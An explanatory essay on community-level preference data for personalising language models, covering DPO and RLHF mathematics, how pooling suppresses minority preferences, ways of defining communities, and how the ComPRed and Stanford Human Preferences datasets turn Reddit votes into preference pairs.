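# Community-level preference data for personalising language models, and whose community is represented

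## Preference tuning and the case for using communities

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its first training, on very large collections of human writing, leaves it able to continue almost any text, including harmful text, and preference tuning is one of the main ways developers turn it into a usable assistant. The judgements usually come from annotators, people recruited for the task, and developers usually pool their judgements to tune one model for everyone. Community-level preference data also records the group behind each judgement, which may be an online forum, a demographic group, a cluster of people with similar tastes or the members of an organisation. A developer can then make the model's answers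 depend on the user's community.

### From a choice between two answers to a tuned model

Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt (the text a user types), a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, ask people to choose the better one, and use the choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from how it answered before this step. Without the penalty, the model can produce answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, or settle on a single high-scoring reply.

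Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the prompt is "What is a mortgage?", and a two-sentence answer scores 1.2 while a two-page answer scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so about 69 people in 100 would pick the short answer. Training a reward model reverses this calculation by searching for the scores that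 make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The score $r$ depends on the prompt and the answer and has no term for the person choosing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They showed that the score can be rewritten in terms of the language model itself, as the degree to which tuning has made an answer more probable than it was before. (A leftover term depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.) Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

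$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(x,y_w) - \beta\, g(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the dispreferred one is $y_l$. The quantity $g(x,y)$ is the amount by which tuning has so far raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The model in training gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The corresponding probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before tuning, is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. The developer sets $\beta$, a positive number, and larger values keep the model closer to the reference.

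For the mortgage pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the two models are identical before tuning, so both values of $g$ are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training might then raise the log-probability of the short answer by 4, making it about 55 times as probable, and lower that of the long answer by 4. The bracket becomes $0.1 \times 4 - 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.8$, its $\sigma$ is 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.371. The pair also has less influence on further training, because each pair is weighted by the probability the model still gives to the wrong ordering, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.31.

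DPO takes little compute and remains widely used; *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation of modern preference alignment. In theory it aims for the same optimum as RLHF, but in practice the two match less closely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence as conditional, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which DPO did worse than RLHF.

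### What pooling does to a disagreement

*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a harder case than mortgage answers, which are a matter of taste. In its example, two communities prefer opposite answers, A and B, to a question about immigration. The pooled data then contain pairs that favour A over B and pairs that favour B over A for the same prompt, and these have opposite effects in DPO. If the groups are the same size, the effects cancel and the model stays the same as the reference model.

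If 60% of the pairs favour A, the loss is lowest when the $\sigma$ term equals 0.6, which means a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. This gap reflects the 60/40 split, but how often the tuned model gives each answer also depends on $\beta$ and the reference model. The tuned model's odds of A against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, because the gap is divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 58. The table shows the results for a reference model that was equally likely to give A or B.

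| Share of people who prefer A | Share of A answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Xiao and colleagues analyse the same formula for RLHF and call the extreme case preference collapse. They also show that setting $\beta = 1$ does not solve the problem, because real reference models already favour some answers heavily. When they drew two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the untuned model very often gave nearly all of the probability to one of the two. If a reference model answers A one time in ten and 60% of people prefer A, the model tuned at $\beta = 1$ would still answer A only 14% of the time, so the majority's preference can also be under-represented. Even a model that matched the 60/40 split exactly would give someone who wants B the wrong answer six times in ten.

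The effect shows up in training runs as well. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on conflicting preference pairs and tracked the reward margin, the gap between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred answers. The margin rose for pairs that reflected the most common belief, but for pairs that reflected the rarest it stayed negative and kept falling, so the model got steadily worse for the minority. Both models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, are small and old, so I read the result as demonstrating the mechanism rather than measuring current systems.

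Training on pooled preferences can fail to recover even the average preference. In a simulation in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), three types of artificial user preferred long, short and mid-length text. A randomly chosen type labelled each pair of texts, and the data did not record which type it was. A reward model trained on these labels agreed with the average of the three types' true scores in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for DPO.

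Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to what they call hidden context: information that affects the choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator was. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The tuned chatbot mentions the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms poorer students. This trade-off arises without anyone judging it acceptable, because the customers' preferences are pooled by a rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove is equivalent to a known voting method, the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every preference-tuning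 objective implies some collective decision rule.

Annotators often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% among trained labellers in two tuning projects from 2022. Yet conventional DPO assumes that annotators' preferences are uniform, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

### Everyone, each person or each community

The share of people who get the answer they prefer can depend on whether a model adapts to communities, to individuals or to neither. Suppose two forums have 100 members each, and 90 members of the first but only 30 of the second prefer answer A to answer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 120 of the 200 people, or 60%. A model that adapts to the forum gives A to the first and B to the second, which satisfies 160 people, or 80%. A model that adapts to each person could satisfy all 200, if it had enough data on each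 of them.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should learn each individual's preferences. A model trained on averaged preferences is fitted to a user who may not exist, and it serves a person with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style badly on all three. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, raise the usual objections that any one user supplies few judgements and that a model for each user is prohibitively expensive. Gârbacea replies that developers can store a person's preferences in an adapter, a small add-on to a shared model, that one existing system serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor, and that other methods need only a few examples per user. These replies seem to me to answer the cost objection better than the data objection, since a new user has supplied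 no examples. Gârbacea lists this "cold start" among the remaining engineering problems.

Privacy is a stronger reason to use community preferences instead of individual ones, and Gârbacea takes it seriously. A detailed record of someone's preferences can reveal their politics, health or sexual orientation even if nobody asked about them, and can make that person easier to manipulate. Community data doesn't require such a record. Reddit, the source that Kumar and colleagues use, releases vote totals but not individual votes. They concede that a forum's name can still reveal its users' beliefs and interests, so community data protects privacy better during collection than when a system later links a particular user to a forum.

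Another argument for using communities is statistical. One person's clicks and votes are noisy, but Lin and Wei expect the noise to average out over a group while differences between groups remain. They call the community a "middle ground" because it is small enough to preserve minority norms that a universal average would hide, and large enough to provide sufficient data.

All of this assumes that members of a community agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. If both forums in the example had split 60 to 40 in favour of A, knowing which forum a person belonged to would not have helped. Even when the forums differ, as they do in the example, 40 people still get the answer they did not want, 10 in one forum and 30 in the other. Preferences are still pooled within each community, so a minority benefits only if it has a community of its own.

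The evidence for the assumption is thinner than its popularity suggests. Kumar and colleagues say openly that they assume uniform preferences within each forum, because vote totals leave them no choice. Yao and colleagues point out that opinions on a question such as foreign trade differ within a town, or within a family. Lin and Wei assert high agreement inside social groups, but their own Reddit data show a mean preference entropy of 1.54 with about four candidate answers per question. Entropy measures spread; for four answers it runs from 0 bits, if everyone backs the same one, to 2 bits, if support is even. A split of 60, 20, 10 and 10% would score about 1.57. (The figure comes from estimated upvotes, and a person can upvote several answers, so it is a rough guide to disagreement.)

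A model may itself exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares real answers to two large social surveys with answers from language models playing the respondents. Demographic group predicted the models' answers more strongly than it predicts real people's. When respondents were grouped by country, this was true of nearly all of 32 question-and-country combinations in two Claude models and a large Llama model. Those models were prompted rather than tuned on community data, but the finding suggests that a group label can lead a model to caricature the group.

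### Where the idea came from

Kumar and colleagues credit recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. The classic technique in these systems, collaborative filtering, matches people with similar tastes and uses the choices of some to predict those of others, so customers with different tastes see different lists.

Language researchers came to the problem through annotation. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) argued for looking beyond the majority vote when annotators disagree on subjective questions, and Kirk and others (2023) made a similar case about feedback for language models. Group-level methods followed. Zhao and others (2023) fitted models to the opinions of groups, though only on multiple-choice questions. Ramesh and others (2024) and Chakraborty and others (2024) proposed ways of tuning for several groups at once. Li and others (2024) gave the model information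 about the person behind each preference, but used few annotators and worked only on summaries. Kumar and colleagues worked at a much larger scale with ComPO, which puts a forum's name before the prompt during tuning. *PrefPalette* (2025) also models preferences by social community, and aims to break them down into underlying values.

### The steps, and whom each one represents

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists the decisions any preference-tuning project must make about its annotators: whom to select, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their answers. A project that uses communities must also decide first where a group's boundary lies, and afterwards which users belong inside it.

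1. **Define the community.** Someone has to draw the line, and it may be the members, a platform or a researcher who has never met them. Who falls outside it?
2. **Gather its preferences.** Developers can read them from votes and other behaviour, or ask recruited members. Do the people who vote or volunteer resemble those who stay silent, and did anyone accept them as spokespeople?
3. **Combine the preferences.** Members will disagree. Does the majority's answer become the community's answer, or does the record keep the split?
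4. **Train the model.** Large communities supply far more pairs than small ones. Whose preferences does the model pick up well, and whose does it fill in from elsewhere?
5. **Test the result.** The judge of whether an answer suits a community may be a member, an outsider or another language model. Whose verdict counts?
6. **Match users to communities.** A user may choose a community or a system may infer one. What happens to a person who belongs to several, or who disagrees with their own?

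## How a community is defined

The case for community data rests on members agreeing with one another more than with outsiders, and whether they do depends on how the community is defined. For example, a nurse in Leeds might post in an online cycling forum. A developer could group her with the forum's other members, with British women in their thirties, with people whose votes or writing resemble hers, or with the members of her trade union. These groups may prefer different answers to the same prompt.

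Users can see a forum's boundary. On Reddit, users found a subreddit (a forum devoted to one topic), volunteer moderators decide which posts stay up, and people choose where to take part. A researcher then decides which forums to include and how much activity counts as membership. This leaves out people whom moderators have banned and people who read but never vote or post. The remaining members would recognise the group because they chose it. However, members of a cycling forum, for example, may see it as a place to talk about bicycles and be surprised to find it used as a guide to how they want medical questions answered.

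Census offices, survey firms and researchers set demographic categories, and people do not choose to join them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and found that annotation projects often reduce identity to binary choices or coarse racial labels. People are left out if they fit no category or if their category has too few people to analyse. One sample of 5,002 annotators, discussed below, contained 23 non-binary people. Most people labelled "woman" or "Nigerian" would accept the label as true of them, but that does not mean they feel that others with the same label share their preferences.

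With a cluster, software finds the group, but a researcher still chooses the data, the measure of similarity and usually the number of clusters. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, and a second model predicts further ratings from that description. The researchers then search 100 such descriptions for the two, four or eight that best predict everyone's ratings when each person is assigned to one of them. One resulting description includes "High tolerance for offensive language". Someone assigned to that description might agree with it if asked, but has never met or heard of the group. People with few recorded ratings are hard to place, and someone with unusual views is still assigned to the nearest cluster.

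An organisation has rules about who belongs and usually keeps a list of members. A union, a patients' association or a professional body decides whom to admit, so the boundary excludes people who are ineligible or can't afford the fee, even when the organisation's work affects them. Members would recognise the group, but they may not accept its officers as spokesmen. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that organisations are worth considering. It tested whether a model could predict employees' answers to workplace questions from their age, gender, job level, education and type of employment. This profile helped little for most attitudes, and the paper suggests that individual experience and organisational context matter more. It inferred this from how little the profile helped, which doesn't show that colleagues agree.

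### Five groupings of the same Reddit users

In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) grouped the same people in five ways and compared the results. They collected 152,761 posts and 16,061,338 comments from 112 subreddits related to well-being in cities, covering January 2022 to April 2026. They kept only users who had written at least ten comments across two or more subreddits, which left 301,429 people. This removes occasional commenters, but also anyone who commented in only one subreddit, however often, so some of a forum's most committed members may be missing.

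| Grouping rule | What puts two users together | Groups kept | Profiled users in those groups | NMI with subreddits | ARI with subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | They are most active in the same subreddit | 112 | All | – | – |
| Graph | They take part in many of the same subreddits | 100 | 43% | 0.586 | 0.251 |
| Text | Their comments are similar in meaning | 80 | All | 0.319 | 0.100 |
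| Hybrid | A mixture of the graph and text rules | 100 | 43% | 0.522 | 0.236 |
| Replies | They reply to each other or to the same people | 100 | Nearly all | 0.327 | 0.129 |

The graph, hybrid and reply rules use the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. For the text rule, a language model converts each user's comments into a list of numbers that reflects their meaning, and a standard clustering method sorts the lists into 80 groups. Ghaffari and colleagues kept the largest groups under each rule and put everyone else into an "other" group, which they left out of the comparison. Judging by their average group sizes, the graph and hybrid rules excluded about 173,000 of the 301,429 users. The reply rule covered almost everybody, but its groups were very uneven in size, with a Gini coefficient of 0.93. The coefficient is 0 when all groups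 are the same size and approaches 1 when one group holds nearly everyone.

The last two columns measure agreement with the subreddit grouping. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a user's group under one rule narrows down their group under the other, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the two rules agree on whether a pair of users belongs together, corrected for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. If two forums have 50 members each, and software makes two clusters, each with 45 people from one forum and 5 from the other, the NMI is 0.53 and the ARI is 0.64.

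The graph rule has a slightly higher NMI than this example but a much lower ARI. That can happen when a rule splits a large forum into several clusters. Knowing someone's cluster still tells you their forum, which keeps the NMI up, but many pairs of people from the same forum are in different clusters, which lowers the ARI. The graph rule also starts from records of who takes part in which subreddit, so some agreement is built in. The text and reply rules don't start from these records, and their ARI scores of 0.10 and 0.13 mean that people who write alike, or who talk to each other, mostly don't share a main forum. The reply groups also had the least similar writing within them.

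To test whether the boundary affects a model's behaviour, Ghaffari and colleagues trained one adapter per rule for Granite 4.1-3B, a small language model from IBM. The adapters learned to imitate real replies, without preference pairs, and the model's instructions named the user's community. The researchers used only the ten largest groups under each rule, which excluded 102 of the 112 subreddits from the subreddit adapter's training. For comparison, they trained a pooled adapter without communities and tested the untuned model. The table gives their measures for the two rules at the extremes.

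| Measure | What it is | Subreddit | Text | Pooled | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Difficulty of predicting real replies; 38 is like guessing among 38 equally likely words (lower is better) | 38.3 | 49.0 | 45.1 | 58.0 |
| Distinct-1 | Share of different words in the generated text | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.263 |
| Distinct-2 | The same for two-word sequences | 0.296 | 0.346 | 0.329 | 0.734 |
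| Vocabulary overlap | Characteristic words found in both generated and real text, divided by those found in either (higher is better) | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| Topic divergence | Gap between the topics of generated and real text (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Sentiment divergence | Gap between their mixes of positive and negative tone (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.302 |
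| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning between each generated reply and the real one (higher is better) | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.829 |
| MAUVE | Similarity between generated and real replies as whole collections (higher is better) | 0.079 | 0.205 | 0.239 | 0.025 |
| Community-F1 | Success of a simple classifier at guessing the community from generated text (higher is better) | 0.262 | 0.132 | – | – |

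Community-F1 measures how identifiable the adapter's communities are. An F1 score balances how often the labels a classifier assigns are right against how many of the true cases it finds. With ten communities, guessing would score about 0.1. The five adapters scored 0.262 for subreddits, 0.239 for the graph rule, 0.224 for the hybrid, 0.167 for replies and 0.132 for text. The order is exactly reversed on MAUVE, where scores rise from 0.079 for subreddits to 0.205 for text, so the adapters whose communities were easiest to tell apart produced collections of replies that looked least like real ones. The subreddit adapter also repeated itself most and strayed furthest from the real mix of topics. It may have been exaggerating each forum's typical subjects, as the models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* exaggerated demographic differences, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

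Ghaffari and colleagues also observe that the closer a rule's groups were to subreddits, the more identifiable its adapter was. They take this as confirmation that the quality of a grouping predicts the model's behaviour, which seems too strong. The evidence is that four rules fall in the same order on two scales, and the text and reply rules are almost tied on one of them. Subreddits also differ by topic. Each test prompt contained the original post, so a reply about rent may reveal a housing forum even if the adapter has learned nothing about its members. The study has no Community-F1 score for the pooled adapter on the same prompts, which would show how much of the effect comes from topic. Each rule also had its own ten groups, so the scores come from different test conversations. None of the nine measures records whether a member would prefer the adapter's answer.

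### How far demographic labels predict judgements

Demographic categories are easy to collect, and a developer who uses them assumes that they carry information about the person. Suppose 60 of 100 people under 35 prefer short answers, compared with 40 of 100 people over 55. A developer who concluded that a 25-year-old wants short answers would be making a mistake, because 40 of the 100 people under 35 don't. Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson. In their example, white annotators may on average be more likely to rate African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that does not mean every white annotator is.

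In the example, age explains 4% of the variation in preferences among the 200 people. (The scale runs from 0%, where age doesn't help predict a preference, to 100%, where it predicts the preference exactly.) Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, made the same calculation for real annotators. In ten sets of ratings, on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony, they separated the effect of the text from the effect of the annotator's characteristics. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, and the dataset with the highest figure included people's attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics. By comparison, a similar set of characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Between 25% and 70% of the variation in ratings came from neither the text nor the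 annotator's recorded characteristics.

Orlikowski and colleagues then tested whether demographic groups help a model predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings of 22,360 online comments by 5,002 US annotators. Their starting model had a separate output layer for each annotator. To this they added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation, taking one attribute at a time. As a control, they shuffled people at random among groups of the same sizes. The results are F1 scores out of 100, averaged so that toxic and non-toxic ratings count equally:

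| Annotators | No groups | Real gender groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Real groups did no better than random ones on any of the four attributes, and no difference was statistically significant. The scores for the 23 non-binary people varied by six or seven points between runs, too much to support a conclusion either way. However, the model had already learned from each annotator's own ratings, so a group label may have had little left to add, whereas community-level data is meant for people who have supplied no ratings.

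In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the annotator. When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, demographics improved the predictions, and ID numbers improved them much more. When the test annotators were new, demographics barely improved the predictions.

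The researchers found the reason by separating annotators with a unique combination of the four attributes from those with a common one. The gains came mainly from annotators with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her demographic profile identifies her, and the model learns her habits instead of anything about Hispanic women. This is strong evidence against using such labels to infer the preferences of members who didn't supply data from those who did, at least for these tasks and these four attributes. Longer profiles may not help, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can lower a model's agreement with human raters.

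One possible reason for the weak predictions is that different parts of a person's identity matter for different texts, so a fixed label can miss the relevant part. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, mark the passages that affected their rating, and say which parts of their identity were relevant, then interviewed five of them. One Black woman cited her gender when judging the job advertisement and her ethnicity when judging the beauty advertisement. Another worker objected that luxury products exclude people on low incomes, yet chose gender as the relevant category. The study was qualitative and did not measure how well any label predicts ratings. Its instructions also encouraged people to connect their judgements to their identity.

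In experiments on three large datasets, Sorensen and colleagues found that clusters computed from ratings predicted people's responses better than the best single demographic grouping did. Two clusters predicted ratings of chatbot toxicity better than the annotator's country did. Four clusters predicted hate speech ratings better than religiosity did, and answers to a US opinion survey better than political ideology did. In the survey, the clusters largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives, so asking a demographic question would have produced much the same groups. In the chatbot data, the clusters cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language. However, a new person has to rate some examples before the system can assign them to a cluster, whereas a demographic label is available at once.

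### When a weak predictor still matters

A label that predicts individual preferences poorly can still be useful for decisions about whole groups. In the example of short and long answers, giving everyone the short answer satisfies 100 of the 200 people. Giving short answers to the younger group and long ones to the older group satisfies 120, even though age explains only 4% of the variation. A developer who recruited only the younger group would also conclude that 60% of users want short answers, when the figure for both groups together is 50%. Orlikowski and colleagues accept this point and say that group attributes can serve as base rates, which are starting estimates to use until there is better information about a person.

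Chatbot preferences differ on average between demographic groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK hold the same conversation with two anonymous models at once and choose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

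These differences are probably real, but ranks can make them look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preference could move one of them several places. Prolific, which recruited the participants, also employs the authors and has an interest in showing that recruitment by demographic group matters. The study's five UK political groups leave out some people, such as supporters of the Scottish National Party. The strongest differences were between age bands, and few people would call their age band their community.

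The categories worth recording seem to depend on the subject. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) used a language model to predict the distribution of answers in whole national populations. On the VITAL benchmark, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the error by 0.199, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. On the GlobalOpinionQA benchmark, it reduced the error by only 0.023. Adding education as well made almost no further difference on either benchmark.

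A language model can match a group's overall answers closely and still match the people in it poorly. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) gave language models profiles of survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the real ones. The profiles brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one in most subject areas, with the largest gains on religion and ethnicity and on people's economic situation. But the models' answers almost entirely failed to reproduce the clusters of real respondents who answered alike. The models were also less accurate for people with rarer patterns of answers.

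## Preferences read from votes and other behaviour

Once a developer has chosen a community, the cheapest record of its members' preferences is their existing online behaviour. Votes, replies, reposts and moderators' decisions are behavioural traces, which people leave for their own purposes and researchers later read as signs of preference. These traces exist in huge numbers, even for communities that nobody would pay to survey. But unlike an annotator, who chooses between two answers, a forum member who upvotes a comment may never have seen the alternative, so researchers have to infer a comparison that perhaps nobody made.

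### How ComPRed turns threads into pairs

ComPRed is the dataset that Kumar and colleagues built to train ComPO. A Reddit thread consists of a post and the comments below it, and users can vote each comment up or down. Kumar and colleagues treat the post as a prompt and the comments as possible answers. They took their threads from Dolma, a public text collection whose Reddit portion dates from April 2023, and processed them in these steps:

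1. They chose 187 subreddits by hand, looking for forums that discuss similar subjects but differ in expertise, values or rules.
2. They kept a thread only if a classifier recognised the post as a question. They removed adult content, text in other languages than English, and anything containing images, video, links, usernames or the word "Reddit".
3. They removed pinned posts and comments, comments by the person who wrote the post, and comments that someone had since deleted or edited. They also dropped any pair in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.
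4. They set aside a random 2.5% of threads for testing.
5. In the remaining threads, they compared comments that reply directly to the post. If the later of two comments had more upvotes, they recorded it as the preferred answer.
6. They discarded pairs in which the preferred comment had less than twice as many upvotes as the other.
7. They kept at most five pairs per thread, chosen at random.

The rule about timing corrects for exposure. An early comment has longer to collect votes, so its higher total may only mean that more people saw it. A later comment that overtakes it has done so despite a handicap. Suppose a thread has four comments:

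| Comment | Posted at | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 12 |
| B | 9:30 | 30 |
| C | 10:00 | 20 |
| D | 11:00 | 45 |

B has 2.5 times as many upvotes as A, D has 3.75 times as many as A, and D has 2.25 times as many as C, so these three pairs enter the dataset. C also has more upvotes than A, and D has more than B, but by less than a factor of two, so those pairs are excluded. B and C form no pair because B, the earlier comment, has more upvotes and might owe them to its head start.

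Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can never be a preferred answer, and the last can never be a dispreferred one. If A had received 500 upvotes, it would have appeared in no pair. The forum's favourite answers are therefore missing when they were posted early, and a model may learn to avoid whatever is typical of early comments, such as brevity.

The result is 1,371,271 training pairs, very unevenly spread:

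| Theme | Subreddits | Training pairs | Average per subreddit | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 19,108 | 9,158 |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 3,849 | 2,937 |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 21,119 | 2,780 |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 2,266 | 3,013 |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 5,729 | 591 |

More than half of the pairs come from the forums on gender and sexuality, and the average finance forum supplies about nine times as many pairs as the average science forum.

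Some of the filters also remove comments that a community values. As Kumar and colleagues point out, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with cited sources, yet the ban on links excludes any answer that links to its sources. The ratio filter is stricter with busy threads than with quiet ones. A pair of comments with 4 and 2 upvotes qualifies, while a pair with 1,000 and 600 does not.

A larger problem is that people vote on each answer separately, whereas the Bradley-Terry model that underlies DPO treats each pair as a choice made by someone who saw both answers. In the example, the record would be the same whether all 12 people who upvoted A also upvoted D or none of them did. Some of them probably left before anyone posted D, and the record wouldn't show that either.

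ComPRed also contains no direct evidence that two communities rank the same answers differently, because each pair of comments comes from one thread in one forum. Kumar and colleagues say that the same two comments would receive very different votes in r/askliberal and r/Conservative. This is plausible, but a model has to infer the disagreement from different questions with different answers.

### The rule's origin in Stanford Human Preferences

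Kumar and colleagues took the timing rule from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits. Its documentation gives the reasoning above and contrasts SHP with ELI5, an earlier Reddit dataset that recorded scores without using posting times. (One line of the documentation states the rule backwards, with the preferred comment written first. The introduction and the description of the data fields both make clear that the preferred comment is the later one.)

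ComPRed's requirement that the winner have twice the score began as advice to users of SHP. SHP includes pairs with any difference in score, but its documentation suggests that people training a model may want to use only pairs with a large score ratio and limit the number from each post. In a test on the r/AskCulinary data, a model trained on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and no more than five per post, predicted the winners of pairs with similar scores better than a model trained on all the pairs.

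SHP also required a score of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment, and it excluded comments by moderators. Kumar and colleagues do not list these safeguards for ComPRed. On Reddit, a score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, so a score of 2 means one net upvote from readers. ComPRed's "upvotes" are probably also scores, since Reddit does not release separate totals for comments.

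The two datasets also cover different kinds of forum. Stanford's researchers chose subreddits where people value helpful answers and comments have some objective basis, such as r/AskBaking and r/AskPhysics. They intended the preference label to mean "more helpful". An upvote in a baking forum plausibly does mean that the advice would work, but in a political forum it may mean that the voter is on the commenter's side or enjoyed the joke. Kumar and colleagues wanted disagreement about values, so they applied the rule to forums more like the political one, which changed what the label meant.

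Even in SHP's favourable conditions, votes are hard to predict from text. A large model trained on all 18 forums picks the higher-scoring comment in 72 to 73% of test pairs (65% to 80% in individual forums), compared with 50% for guessing. According to the documentation, a model trained on one forum, such as cooking, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars. Some of the errors must be due to the model's limitations, but others probably reflect luck and exposure, which can't be read from a comment's wording.

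### Estimating a spread of opinion from net scores

A preference pair records which answer won but not how divided the voters were. For one task in CommunityBench, Lin and Wei asked a model to predict how a community's support is spread over about four comments, so they needed an estimate of the true spread to compare with the prediction.

Reddit's data give only a comment's net score, upvotes minus downvotes. Lin and Wei note that 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes produce the same net score as 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. Their solution has two stages. They first estimate each comment's upvotes $U$ and downvotes $D$, using its net score and the share of votes on the post itself that were positive, which Reddit does publish. They then smooth the estimate by adding some imaginary votes:

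$$\hat{a} = \frac{r k_0 + U}{k_0 + U + D}$$

Here $r$ is the post's share of positive votes, $k_0$ is the number of imaginary votes, and $\hat{a}$ is the comment's smoothed approval. Smoothing stops a comment with a single upvote from counting as universally popular. To get a distribution over the comments, Lin and Wei divide each comment's numerator, the expected upvotes $r k_0 + U$, by the sum of the numerators for all the comments.

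Suppose that we somehow knew the real votes in their example, that 60% of the votes on the post were positive, and that $k_0$ is 20. Each comment then gets 12 imaginary upvotes and 8 imaginary downvotes:

| | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 10 up, 5 down | 100 up, 95 down |
| Net score | 5 | 5 |
| Smoothed approval | 22/35 = 0.63 | 112/215 = 0.52 |
| Expected upvotes | 22 | 112 |
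| Share of the distribution | 16% | 84% |

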